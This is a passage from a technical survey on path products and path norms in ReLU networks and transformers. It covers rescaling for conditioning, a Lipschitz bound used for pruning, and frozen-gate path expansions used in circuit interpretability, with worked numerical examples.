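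P has one row per path, so it is too large to store for a network of practical size. But JᵀJ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ and only one row per weight. To simplify further, the final criterion uses only the diagonal of JᵀJ, whose entries are Path-SGD's divisors γ, with bias paths included. PathCond chooses the rescaling that minimizes the ratio of the arithmetic mean of these entries to their geometric mean. This ratio is 1 when all the entries are equal and larger otherwise.

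The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the diagonal entries with one backward pass.
2. Go through the hidden units one at a time, setting each unit's scaling factor to its best value given the others. The best value is the positive root of a quadratic equation.
3. Repeat step 2, usually fewer than ten times, then rescale the weights and train as usual.

In the two-weight network, the entries are u² and v², so PathCond makes the two weights equal in size. The running example's ten entries range from 2 to 45, and the best rescaling narrows this to about 5.5 to 16. Rescaling can't make all ten entries equal because there are only four scaling factors.

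The main experiments trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, hidden layers of 500 units, batch normalization and a learning rate of 0.001. Compared with standard starting weights, PathCond reduced the number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy by a factor of up to 1.5. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. On a convolutional network, PathCond's best test accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for standard starting weights. Computing the rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one epoch.

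The most informative baseline is Equinormalization, which rescales the network at every training step to keep a norm of the weights small. It also removes the arbitrary choice of scale, but without using paths. It did not speed up training in the fully connected networks, and it also reached 77% in the convolutional one. This is some evidence that the path criterion does more than balance the weights, though it comes from a comparison with only one alternative.

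If all layers have similar widths and the starting weights have the usual size, the diagonal entries are already nearly equal, so PathCond has little to correct. It should therefore help most when widths vary or the starting weights are small. Results for autoencoders trained on MNIST digits are consistent with this. PathCond lowered the final training loss in every case, and the effect was larger for networks with narrower middle layers.

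The gains also shrank at higher learning rates. Rescaling changes how far each gradient step moves the function, so part of the speed-up at a learning rate of 0.001 may come from larger effective steps. The paper leaves combining PathCond with Adam and other adaptive optimizers to future work, so it does not show whether PathCond would still help with the optimizers commonly used for large models.

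## Bounding the effect of removing weights

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. The products of weights along paths bound how much this can change the output, and rescaling the weights without changing the network's function leaves the bound the same. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* derives this bound from a theorem that compares a network's outputs under two settings of its weights. The theorem covers networks with biases, pooling and skip connections.

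### A Lipschitz bound in the weights

Let θ and θ′ be two settings of a network's weights and biases, and suppose that no weight or bias is positive in one and negative in the other. Then for every input x,

‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁.

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. On the right, ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input coordinate, and the last factor is the sum of the absolute changes in all the path products. The maximum includes 1 because bias paths start from a constant 1. Without biases, ‖x‖∞ can replace the maximum.

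If the gates were the same for both settings, the output would be linear in the path products, so each active path would change it by the path's starting coordinate times the change in its product. To handle gates that differ, the proof moves gradually from θ to θ′ and applies this argument to each stretch on which no gate switches. The output is continuous in the weights, so it doesn't jump at a switch, and the changes on the stretches add up to the total change.

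This works only if the gates switch finitely often and no path product reverses direction along the route. Whether these conditions hold depends on the route chosen. For example, suppose two consecutive weights on a path change from (1, 3) to (3, 1). Their product is 3 at both ends, but along a straight line it rises to 4 at (2, 2) and then falls back to 3. It moves by 2 in total, although its net change is zero.

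The proof therefore moves each weight from w to w′ along

sign(w) · |w|^(1−t) · |w′|^t, with t going from 0 to 1.

Each path product then only increases, only decreases, or stays constant, so the total distance it moves equals the distance between its endpoint values. In the example, the weights are 3^t and 3^(1−t), and their product is always 3. The curve is also analytic, meaning a power series describes it near each point. Between switches, the input to each unit is therefore analytic in t too, so on a closed interval it is either zero throughout or zero at only finitely many points. Each unit thus switches only finitely many times.

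The formula for the curve requires nonzero weights, but pruning sets weights to zero. The theorem still applies then, because it holds for arbitrarily small nonzero weights and, by continuity, in the limit as those weights go to zero.

### Why the signs must agree

The networks 2·max(0, 3x) and −2·max(0, −3x) from earlier both have path product 6, so the distance between their path-liftings is zero, but at x = 1 they output 6 and 0. To change one into the other, both weights must pass through zero. The path product then falls to 0 and returns to 6, a total movement of 12 that is not included in the distance between the endpoints.

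If some weights have opposite signs in the two networks, we can still apply the theorem twice, first between the original network and one in which those weights are zero, then between that network and the second. In this example, that limits the change at x = 1 to 6 + 6 = 12. Pruning weights or rounding them to fewer digits never gives a weight the opposite sign, and neither does a small enough gradient step if no weight starts at zero.

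### Scoring a weight by the paths through it

Setting one weight to zero makes the product of every path through it zero and leaves the other products unchanged, so the distance in the theorem is the sum of the absolute values of the products that became zero. Gonon and colleagues call this sum the weight's path-magnitude, and rescaling doesn't change it. They prune the weights with the lowest path-magnitudes first.

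One backward pass through the forward-pass computation of the L1 path norm is enough to score every weight and bias. As a function of a single weight w, the norm has the form c·|w| + r, where c and r depend only on the other weights. Its derivative is c times the sign of w, and multiplying that by w gives c·|w|, which is the weight's score.

In the running example, the forward pass gives a1 the value 3, and the backward pass gives b1 the value 3. The edge between them has weight 1, so its score is 3 · 1 · 3 = 9, the sum of the absolute products 6 and 3.

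When several weights are removed, the sum of their scores is still an upper bound on the distance, but it counts a path once for each removed weight on it. The edges a1→b1 and b1→y have scores of 9 and 15, which sum to 24, more than the whole path norm of 22. Every path through the first edge also uses the second, so the actual distance is 15. The path norm before pruning minus the path norm after pruning gives this distance exactly, 22 − 7 = 15, and takes two forward passes to compute. The subtraction also works when rounding always moves weights towards zero. If rounding makes some weights larger and others smaller, the difference between the norms can be less than the distance.

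### Removing one edge from the example

At the input (3, 1), the largest coordinate is 3, so removing the edge a1→b1 can change the output by at most 3 · 9 = 27. An older bound for layered networks, which multiplies the largest change in any weight by factors for width, depth and layer norms, gives 2,016. If we multiply a1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the older bound rises to 11,340, while the path bound stays at 27.

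As calculated earlier, removing the edge actually lowers the output from −10 to −13, and with frozen gates it would fall to −25. If w is the weight on this edge, the output is

y = 3 · max(0, 5w − 4) − 13.

As w shrinks from 1 to 0, the output stops falling at w = 0.8, where b1 switches off.

The table shows the effect of removing each of the ten weights at (3, 1), one at a time.

| Edge removed | Weight | Score | Largest possible change | Change with frozen gates | True change |
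|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a1 | 2 | 8 | 24 | −12 | +2 |
| x2 → a1 | −1 | 4 | 12 | +2 | +2 |
| x1 → a2 | 1 | 5 | 15 | +15 | +15 |
| x2 → a2 | 1 | 5 | 15 | +5 | +5 |
| a1 → b1 | 1 | 9 | 27 | −15 | −3 |
| a2 → b1 | −1 | 6 | 18 | +12 | +12 |
| a1 → b2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | +5 | +5 |
| a2 → b2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | +8 | +8 |
| b1 → y | 3 | 15 | 45 | −3 | −3 |
| b2 → y | −1 | 7 | 21 | +13 | +13 |

Freezing the gates gives the right answer in the eight cases where no unit switches. For the edge from x1 to a1, it even predicts a change in the wrong direction, because removing this edge switches off both a1 and b1.

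The bound holds in every row, with equality for the edge from x1 to a2. But the scores are a poor guide to how much removing each edge changes the output at this input. The edge from b1 to y has the highest score, yet removing it changes the output by only 3, because b1 is small here. At (3, −3), which has the same largest absolute coordinate, removing it changes the output by 27.

A path's contribution is also different from the effect of deleting it. The path x1 → a1 → b1 → y contributes 18 at (3, 1). No single edge belongs to this path alone, but we can isolate it by giving b1 its own copy of a1 and cutting the copy's edge from x1. The copy then receives −1 and switches off. As a result, b1 receives −4 and also switches off, and the output falls from −10 to −13, a drop of only 3. The drop differs from 18 because the contribution is calculated with the gates at their current values, and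 deleting the path changes some of those gates. Researchers who look for circuits by removing components measure the effect of deletion.

### The same score in SynFlow

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, had already used this score to prune networks before training. Their method, SynFlow, replaces the weights with their absolute values, multiplies the layers' matrices together and adds up the entries of the result to get a total R. The score of a weight w is w · ∂R/∂w. For a layered network without biases, R is the L1 path norm, as Tanaka and colleagues point out, so the scores equal the path-magnitudes. In the running example, R is 22 and the edge a1→b1 scores 9. The later theorem adds a bound on how much the output can change.

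SynFlow's main purpose is to avoid *layer collapse*, in which pruning removes every weight in one layer and so cuts every path. In a layered network without biases, each path crosses each layer exactly once, so the scores in every layer add up to the path norm. In the table, the scores of the four weights in the first layer total 22, as do those of the four in the second and the two in the third. A layer with many weights therefore has low scores on average, and removing the lowest-scoring weights all at once can empty it.

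SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds and recomputes the scores after each one. As a layer loses weights, fewer weights share the layer's total score, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that no layer loses all its weights while this can be avoided, provided that the weights removed in each round have a total score smaller than that of a whole layer.

They tested SynFlow on 12 combinations of image classifiers and datasets, keeping as few as one weight in 10,000. When fewer than about one weight in 30 remained, SynFlow consistently gave better accuracy after training than random pruning, magnitude pruning (which removes the smallest weights) and two methods based on gradients of the training loss, SNIP and GraSP. With milder pruning, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better. The other methods scored the weights only once, so part of SynFlow's advantage may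 come from rescoring. However, a version of SNIP with repeated scoring still caused layer collapse long before the theoretical limit.

### Pruning a trained ResNet-18

Gonon and colleagues tested path-magnitude on a trained network instead. They followed much the same procedure as in their earlier pruning experiment with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but pruned once instead of 19 times. In some runs, they first rescaled the trained network by multiplying randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096 and compensating in the next layer. The table shows the final test accuracy. The unpruned network's accuracy was 67.7%.

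| Share of weights removed | Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling | Magnitude | Magnitude after random rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Without rescaling, the two methods are nearly equal. Path-magnitude is 0.2 to 0.5 points lower at every pruning level, though the table has no error ranges and the training settings were the standard ones for magnitude pruning. Rescaling doesn't change which weights path-magnitude removes, but it ruins magnitude pruning at high levels. Few people would rescale a network this severely before pruning it, so in practice path-magnitude protects against an unusual problem. *What Survives of Path Norms?* lists pruning among the continuing uses of path-lifting, and this experiment supports that mainly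 in that the scores are well defined and take little computation.

The times below are in milliseconds and are for scoring every weight once on one A100 GPU. Loss sensitivity is an estimate of how much removing each weight would raise the loss, and its two times are for batches of 1 and 128 images.

| Network | Magnitude | Path-magnitude | Loss sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.5 | 14 | 13 to 60 |
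| VGG-16 | 1.4 | 61 | 31 to 675 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.2 | 32 | 51 to 155 |

In theory, loss sensitivity is also unchanged by rescaling, but the fast random estimate used here is not. Unlike path-magnitude, loss sensitivity depends on the data and the loss.

Gonon and colleagues computed the scores only once, and suggest that updating them as weights are removed could improve the results. Jointly optimizing the whole set of weights to remove would be difficult, but at the measured speed, 100 rounds of simple rescoring in the style of SynFlow would take only about three seconds for ResNet-18.

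### The size of the guarantee on a real network

The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the theorem bounds the change in output immediately after pruning, while the accuracies come from networks retrained for 85 epochs. The bound is also far too large to be useful. Gonon and colleagues measured an L1 path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a pretrained ResNet-18. Its last layer has 512,000 weights, and every path uses exactly one of them, apart from those that start at the output biases. The average score of these weights is therefore about 2.5 × 10²⁴. For input values of up to 2.64, the bound allows the outputs to change by up to 6.7 × 10²⁴ in total when a weight with the average score is removed, while the largest margin on any training image is about 30.

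The bound guarantees a total change of at most 1 only if pruning lowers the path norm by no more than about 0.4, from a starting value of 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even for the sparsest ResNet-18, whose path norm is about 10¹⁷, the allowed reduction would be a negligible fraction of the norm. The bound is loose for the same reasons as the path norm's other guarantees, including that it counts inactive paths and ignores cancellation between paths. Gonon and colleagues propose looking for versions that use other norms of the change in path products, or that bound the average change over a distribution of inputs.

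## Path sums in transformers with frozen gates

Once we know a transformer's attention weights, its output is also a sum over paths. The main difference from a ReLU network is that a transformer carries a vector at each token position, so the fixed part of a path is a product of matrices.

### Multiplying out one attention layer

Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has one attention layer and no MLP, biases, or normalization. The vector t(j) represents the token at position j, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix E maps t(j) to x(j) = E · t(j), the initial value of the residual stream at that position.

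An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. At position i, each head takes three steps:

1. Multiply each x(j) by a value matrix V, which gives a much shorter vector.
2. Average these vectors over the positions up to i, using the attention weights a(i, j).
3. Multiply the average by an output matrix O.

The attention weights are numbers, so we can move them in front of the matrices. The head's output is then the sum of a(i, j) · OV · x(j) over the positions j, and the value and output matrices act as a single matrix OV. Finally, the unembedding matrix U turns the residual stream into logits, the scores for the possible next tokens:

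logits(i) = U · [ x(i) + Σ a(i, j) · OV · x(j) ], with the sum over all heads and positions.

Each head has its own a, O and V. Multiplying out the bracket gives the path expansion:

logits(i) = UE · t(i) + Σ a(i, j) · UOVE · t(j).

The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term passes through one head and brings information from position j. For each pair of tokens, the matrix UOVE has an entry that gives the effect of reading one token on the score of the other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion entries per head.

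A head's attention weights depend on the current token and the tokens it can read, while UOVE links only the token the head reads to the predicted token. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors. If a head reads "keep" to help predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", it must also raise the scores for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

The attention weights come from a separate calculation. The head multiplies x(i) by one further matrix and each x(j) by another, then takes the inner products of the results. Softmax turns these scores into weights. To set this calculation aside, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with the weights frozen at their recorded values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

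### Paths through several layers

With 12 heads in each of two attention layers, the expansion has 13 · 13 = 169 terms, because a path can take any head in a layer or bypass them all. One term is the direct path, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. Elhage and colleagues call a two-head term a virtual attention head. Its matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. Its attention weight from position i to position k is the sum of a₂(i, j) · a₁(j, k) over the positions j in between, where a₁ and a₂ are the heads' attention weights in the first and second layers.

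Elhage and colleagues measured how much the longer paths matter in a small two-layer model without computing the terms one by one. They froze the attention weights and ran the model without adding the heads' outputs to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. They saved these outputs and added them in the next run in place of new ones, so no path could go through more than one head. The drop in loss from one run to the next shows how much paths with one more head contribute. The two-head paths contributed little in this model, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that they matter more in larger models.

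Path expansion had precursors. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie described a residual network with n blocks as a collection of 2ⁿ paths, because a signal can go either through each block or around it. Elhage and colleagues also credit Dong and colleagues (2021) with deriving the same path structure for self-attention, in a study of what transformers can express.

### ReLU gates and attention gates

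In both kinds of network, each path contributes a fixed product of weights times a gate that depends on the input.

| | ReLU network | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Each step of a path | from one unit to the next | through a head or past it |
| Fixed part | product of weights | product of matrices |
| Gate for one step | 0 or 1 | attention weight between 0 and 1 |
| What sets the gate | sign of the unit's input | scores of all the positions the head can read |

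All the ReLUs in a layer can be off at once, but a head's attention weights always add up to 1. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it often puts most of its weight on a default token, such as the first one, whose value vector is small. A path through that token may then have a large gate but contribute very little, so Elhage and colleagues plot attention weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors.

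Attention weights generally change whenever the input does, unlike ReLU gates, which stay constant throughout a linear region. The frozen model is therefore guaranteed to match the real one only on the prompt used to compute the frozen attention weights.

### Adding an MLP

MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could not linearize these blocks as they had linearized attention, because of the smooth activation function GELU. With ReLU neurons, the expansion stays exact because each neuron only adds another gate of 0 or 1.

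An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how attention and MLP paths combine. Suppose the prompt has two tokens with embeddings 2 and 1, and we want the output at the second position. One attention head gives the first token a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25, and its value and output weights multiply to 2. A ReLU neuron then reads the residual stream with weight 1 and writes back to it with weight −0.5.

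After the attention layer, the residual stream is 1 + 0.75 · 2 · 2 + 0.25 · 2 · 1 = 4.5. This is positive, so the neuron is on and adds −0.5 · 4.5 = −2.25, which leaves an output of 2.25. Three routes lead to the neuron, and each can continue through it or around it, so there are six paths.

| Path | Token | Fixed product | Gates | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second token, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
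| First token, head | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Second token, head | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second token, neuron | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First token, head, neuron | 2 | −1 | 0.75 · 1 | −1.5 |
| Second token, head, neuron | 1 | −1 | 0.25 · 1 | −0.25 |
| Sum | | | | 2.25 |

Adding up the coefficients for each token gives the frozen linear function, 0.75 · (first token) + 0.75 · (second token).

### Smooth activations and normalization

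Current language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which we can also write as the input times a gate. SiLU, also called Swish, is z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). GELU is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 1, the gate is 0.73 for SiLU and 0.84 for GELU. If the neuron in the example used SiLU, its gate would be σ(4.5) ≈ 0.989, so the last three terms would shrink by about 1% and the output would be about 2.27.

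With a ReLU, the gate equals the slope of the function, so ordinary backpropagation gives the path sums. With smooth functions, the gate and the slope differ. At z = 1, the slope of SiLU is 0.93, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 0.93, but the output is 0.73. Researchers therefore treat the gate as a constant when computing derivatives. This changes the backward pass but not the model's output.

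Normalization needs the same treatment. Before each block, most language models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size. RMSNorm, a common version, uses the root mean square of the entries. For the vector (3, 4), the denominator is about 3.54 and the result is about (0.85, 1.13). Rescaling the vector by a positive factor leaves the result unchanged, so the true derivative along the vector is zero, and so is input times gradient. If we freeze the denominator, normalization becomes multiplication by a constant, and input times gradient recovers the result exactly.

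In the scalar example, a normalization step that divided the neuron's input by 3 would also divide each of the last three terms by 3, raising the output to 3.75. Elhage and colleagues describe this effect as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through the step. They note that it makes paths through different layers harder to compare, since each layer has its own denominator.

### Gated MLPs and the half rule

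The MLP neurons in models such as Llama 3 have two inputs. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same residual stream, z and u, and outputs

SiLU(z) · u = σ(z) · z · u.

With σ(z) frozen, the MLP still multiplies two linear functions of the residual stream, z and u, so doubling the residual stream quadruples the output. For a function like this, input times gradient gives twice the output. For example, 3x² has slope 6x, and x · 6x = 6x². For a path through five such MLPs, the factor would be 2⁵ = 32.

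The *half rule* halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals in this way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the contributions then add up to the output again. The rule comes from layerwise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's decisions.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, instead freezes all of SiLU(z) and lets only u vary with the input. This also reproduces the output exactly but divides the credit differently. Suppose z = 2 comes entirely from one token and u = 3 entirely from another. The neuron outputs 0.88 · 2 · 3 ≈ 5.3. The half rule gives each token about 2.6, while Golden's method gives all 5.3 to the second token and nothing to the first. Each input's contribution in a gated MLP therefore depends on which factor we choose to call the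 gate, whereas in a ReLU network without biases the gradient determines it.

*Bilinear* layers avoid this choice by leaving out σ altogether. Each neuron outputs z · u, which we can multiply out in full. For instance,

(x1 + 2x2) · (3x1 − x2) = 3x1² + 5x1x2 − 2x2².

The coefficients depend only on the weights and hold for every input, so nothing needs to be frozen. Each term describes the joint effect of two input coordinates rather than the effect of one. Pearce and colleagues (2025) propose such layers as replacements for ordinary MLPs to make models easier to interpret from their weights. But the degree can double with each layer, so ten bilinear layers in a row can produce terms with 1,024 factors. A transformer with bilinear MLPs still has attention weights and normalization denominators that depend on the input.

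### The exact linear map for one prompt

A whole language model becomes a linear function of its input embeddings when every gate is frozen. Golden computes this function as one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, which the unembedding matrix turns into logits. Many recent models have no biases in their linear layers, so the function has no constant term.

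In the first version of the work, Golden tested Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other model families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found relative errors of around one in a million in single precision. The later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The ordinary gradient, without frozen gates, does not come close to reproducing the output. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a single graphics processor. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear because the matrices are valid only for the exact prompt and must be recomputed for every new one.

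A few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and many correspond to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in several models decode to words about bridges and the San Francisco area. In a pilot test, Golden took a matrix from an intermediate layer for the prompt "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The published results are single examples from three models, so they do not show how reliably this works.

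The tiny errors confirm that the algebra and the code are correct, but they are not evidence that these matrices are the right explanation. For Llama 3.2 3B, the eight matrices have about 75 million entries but only have to reproduce 3,072 output numbers. Infinitely many other sets of matrices would do so too, including those the half rule gives.

Finding one linear map that works for many inputs is much harder. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits a single matrix to each MLP block across all inputs. In GPT-2, the best matrix explains 99.6% of the variance in the output of block 2 but only 22% in block 8. Most of the variance in block 8's output must therefore come from gates that change with the input. The pattern differs between models of the same size, so it depends on what a model has learned.

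*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and estimates a single map for a fixed question that a vision-language model answers about many images. It uses the model's ordinary derivatives and assumes that every relevant image patch goes through an equal share of the same map. The map is approximate, and an estimate from a single image is noisy.

### Graphs over learned features

A single matrix per token adds up all the paths, so it doesn't show the intermediate steps. To find a circuit, researchers need to know which internal units the important paths go through. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces neurons with learned *features*.

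They start with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. In their *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature outputs zero if its input is below a threshold and otherwise outputs the input unchanged, so its gate is 0 or 1, as with a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstructed MLP outputs plus a penalty for using many features.

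Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

This is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. It uses the original model's attention weights and normalization denominators from that prompt, and adds the transcoder's error back in at each layer as a constant, so all its activations match the original model's. The two models may still work differently, so the researchers also change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They report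 that the effects generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

The results form an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. An edge from one feature to another has the weight

The first feature's direct contribution to the second feature's input is (activation of the first feature) × Σ (output direction of the first) · (path matrix) · (input direction of the second), where the sum is over all paths between them that pass through no other feature.

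Each step of such a path either follows the residual stream, which leaves the signal unchanged, or goes through a head, which multiplies it by a frozen attention weight and an OV matrix. Multiplying the steps gives the path matrix. In the scalar example, the neuron would have an edge of 3 from the first token and an edge of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from the second, where the sum combines the direct path and the path through the head. The two edges add up to 4.5, the neuron's input. The edges into any feature likewise add up to its input, apart from fixed biases.

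In one case study, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main groups of paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each group runs through features for producing its word's first letter and ends at the logit for "DAG".

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale them so that the weights into each node add up to 1, and multiply them along every path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all paths that start at it. This resembles the L1 path norm, except that the edge weights already include the gates for one prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

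Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. They also mention that the same graphs can use ordinary neurons instead of features.

### Finding circuits among neurons

Arora and colleagues tested that option. They froze the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the σ(z) factor of each SiLU, applied the half rule, and used the resulting gradients to find important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 at every token position.

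The task was subject-verb agreement. The model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Four sets of sentences covered simple subjects and subjects followed by extra words, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each set, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. A neuron's score for a pair was the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the frozen-gate gradient of the difference between the two verbs' logits. They averaged each neuron's scores over the pairs and took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit.

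They then tested the circuits in the original model, with all its gates free to change. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the logit gap remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average, and 4.8 with only the neurons outside the circuit at their averages. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

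About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over the four sets. The same neuron at two token positions counts twice. Circuits of these neurons did about as well as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features.

Two choices made such small circuits possible. The first was to use the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the neurons' contributions together, and the change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the scoring method. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the ordinary gradient over a series of steps as an activation moves from its value in one sentence to its value in the other. Arora and colleagues ran it with ten backward passes. The frozen-gate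 method needs only one, and it produced smaller circuits that were equally faithful. For a linear function the two methods agree, because the gradient is the same at every step.

The frozen-gate method was also better at scoring neurons without paired sentences and at scoring the connections between neurons. Keeping about 100,000 connections among 1,000 preselected neurons gave a faithfulness above 80%. The advantage was less clear for larger components. On a public benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the average error was 0.08 for the frozen-gate method, 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients, and 0.08 for a method using a single ordinary gradient. This suggests that freezing the gates helps most when the units are individual neurons.

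Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched those Anthropic researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable constant changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

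Because people chose the 23 neurons by reading their descriptions, the match with the earlier groups is weaker evidence than the change in the answers. In a broader test of 50 questions of the same kind, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The subject-verb sentences also follow fixed templates, so a circuit of 200 neurons for that task is weak evidence of how many neurons less predictable text would need.

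## What path products and path norms say about transformer circuits

When a transformer's gates are frozen at their values for one prompt, each path contributes a product of weight matrices, which is the same for every prompt, multiplied by those gate values. The matrix product determines what effect the path could have on any prompt, and the gates determine how much of that effect occurs on the given prompt. The errors that Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only models, such as raising the score for "keep … in bay", follow from the matrix products alone. These products are harder to interpret in larger models.

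### Fixed products and interference

Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections between transcoder features that hold for every prompt. When one feature writes to the residual stream and a later feature reads from it directly, the connection has a fixed strength, called the *virtual weight*. This is the inner product of the second feature's input direction with the sum of the first feature's output directions over the layers in between. On any prompt, this direct path contributes the virtual weight times the first feature's activation.

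The problem is interference, which arises because millions of features share one residual stream. Almost every pair has some virtual weight, and it can be large even if the two features are never active on the same text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The path norm of max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has a similar flaw, because it counts two paths that are never active together. The sum of a language model's absolute virtual weights would include a vast number of connections between features that are never active on the same text.

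One remedy is to adjust each virtual weight V using the activations a(s) and a(t) of the source and target features on real text:

adjusted weight = V · (average of a(s) · a(t)) / (average of a(t)).

If the virtual weight V is 10 but the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. If V is 0.1 but the source has an activation of 50 whenever the target is active, the adjusted weight is 5. Ameisen and colleagues found the adjusted connections much easier to interpret. But they also found that connections with very small virtual weights can rank near the top, so the ranking depends heavily on the activation statistics.

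The adjustment also misses inhibition. If one feature always keeps another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection explains why the second feature is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer.

The other remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5. Fixed products can therefore describe a general mechanism, but researchers need data from prompts to know which products matter.

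### Symmetries of transformer weights

An attention head's value matrix V and output matrix O affect the model only through their product OV, which stays the same if V is replaced with GV and O with OG⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G. The query and key matrices have the same kind of symmetry, since their product determines the attention scores. A head allows every invertible G because it has no nonlinearity between V and O, whereas a ReLU unit allows only a positive scaling factor. In GPT-2 Small, V and O have 98,304 weights per head and G has 64² = 4,096 entries, so about 4% of the directions in their weight space are redundant, compared with 0.1% for the digit network of Glorot and colleagues.

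Kim (2026) explains in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that some current designs have fewer symmetries. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, rule out most choices of G for the query–key pair but still allow a scaling factor. Heads that share a key matrix must also share this scaling factor.

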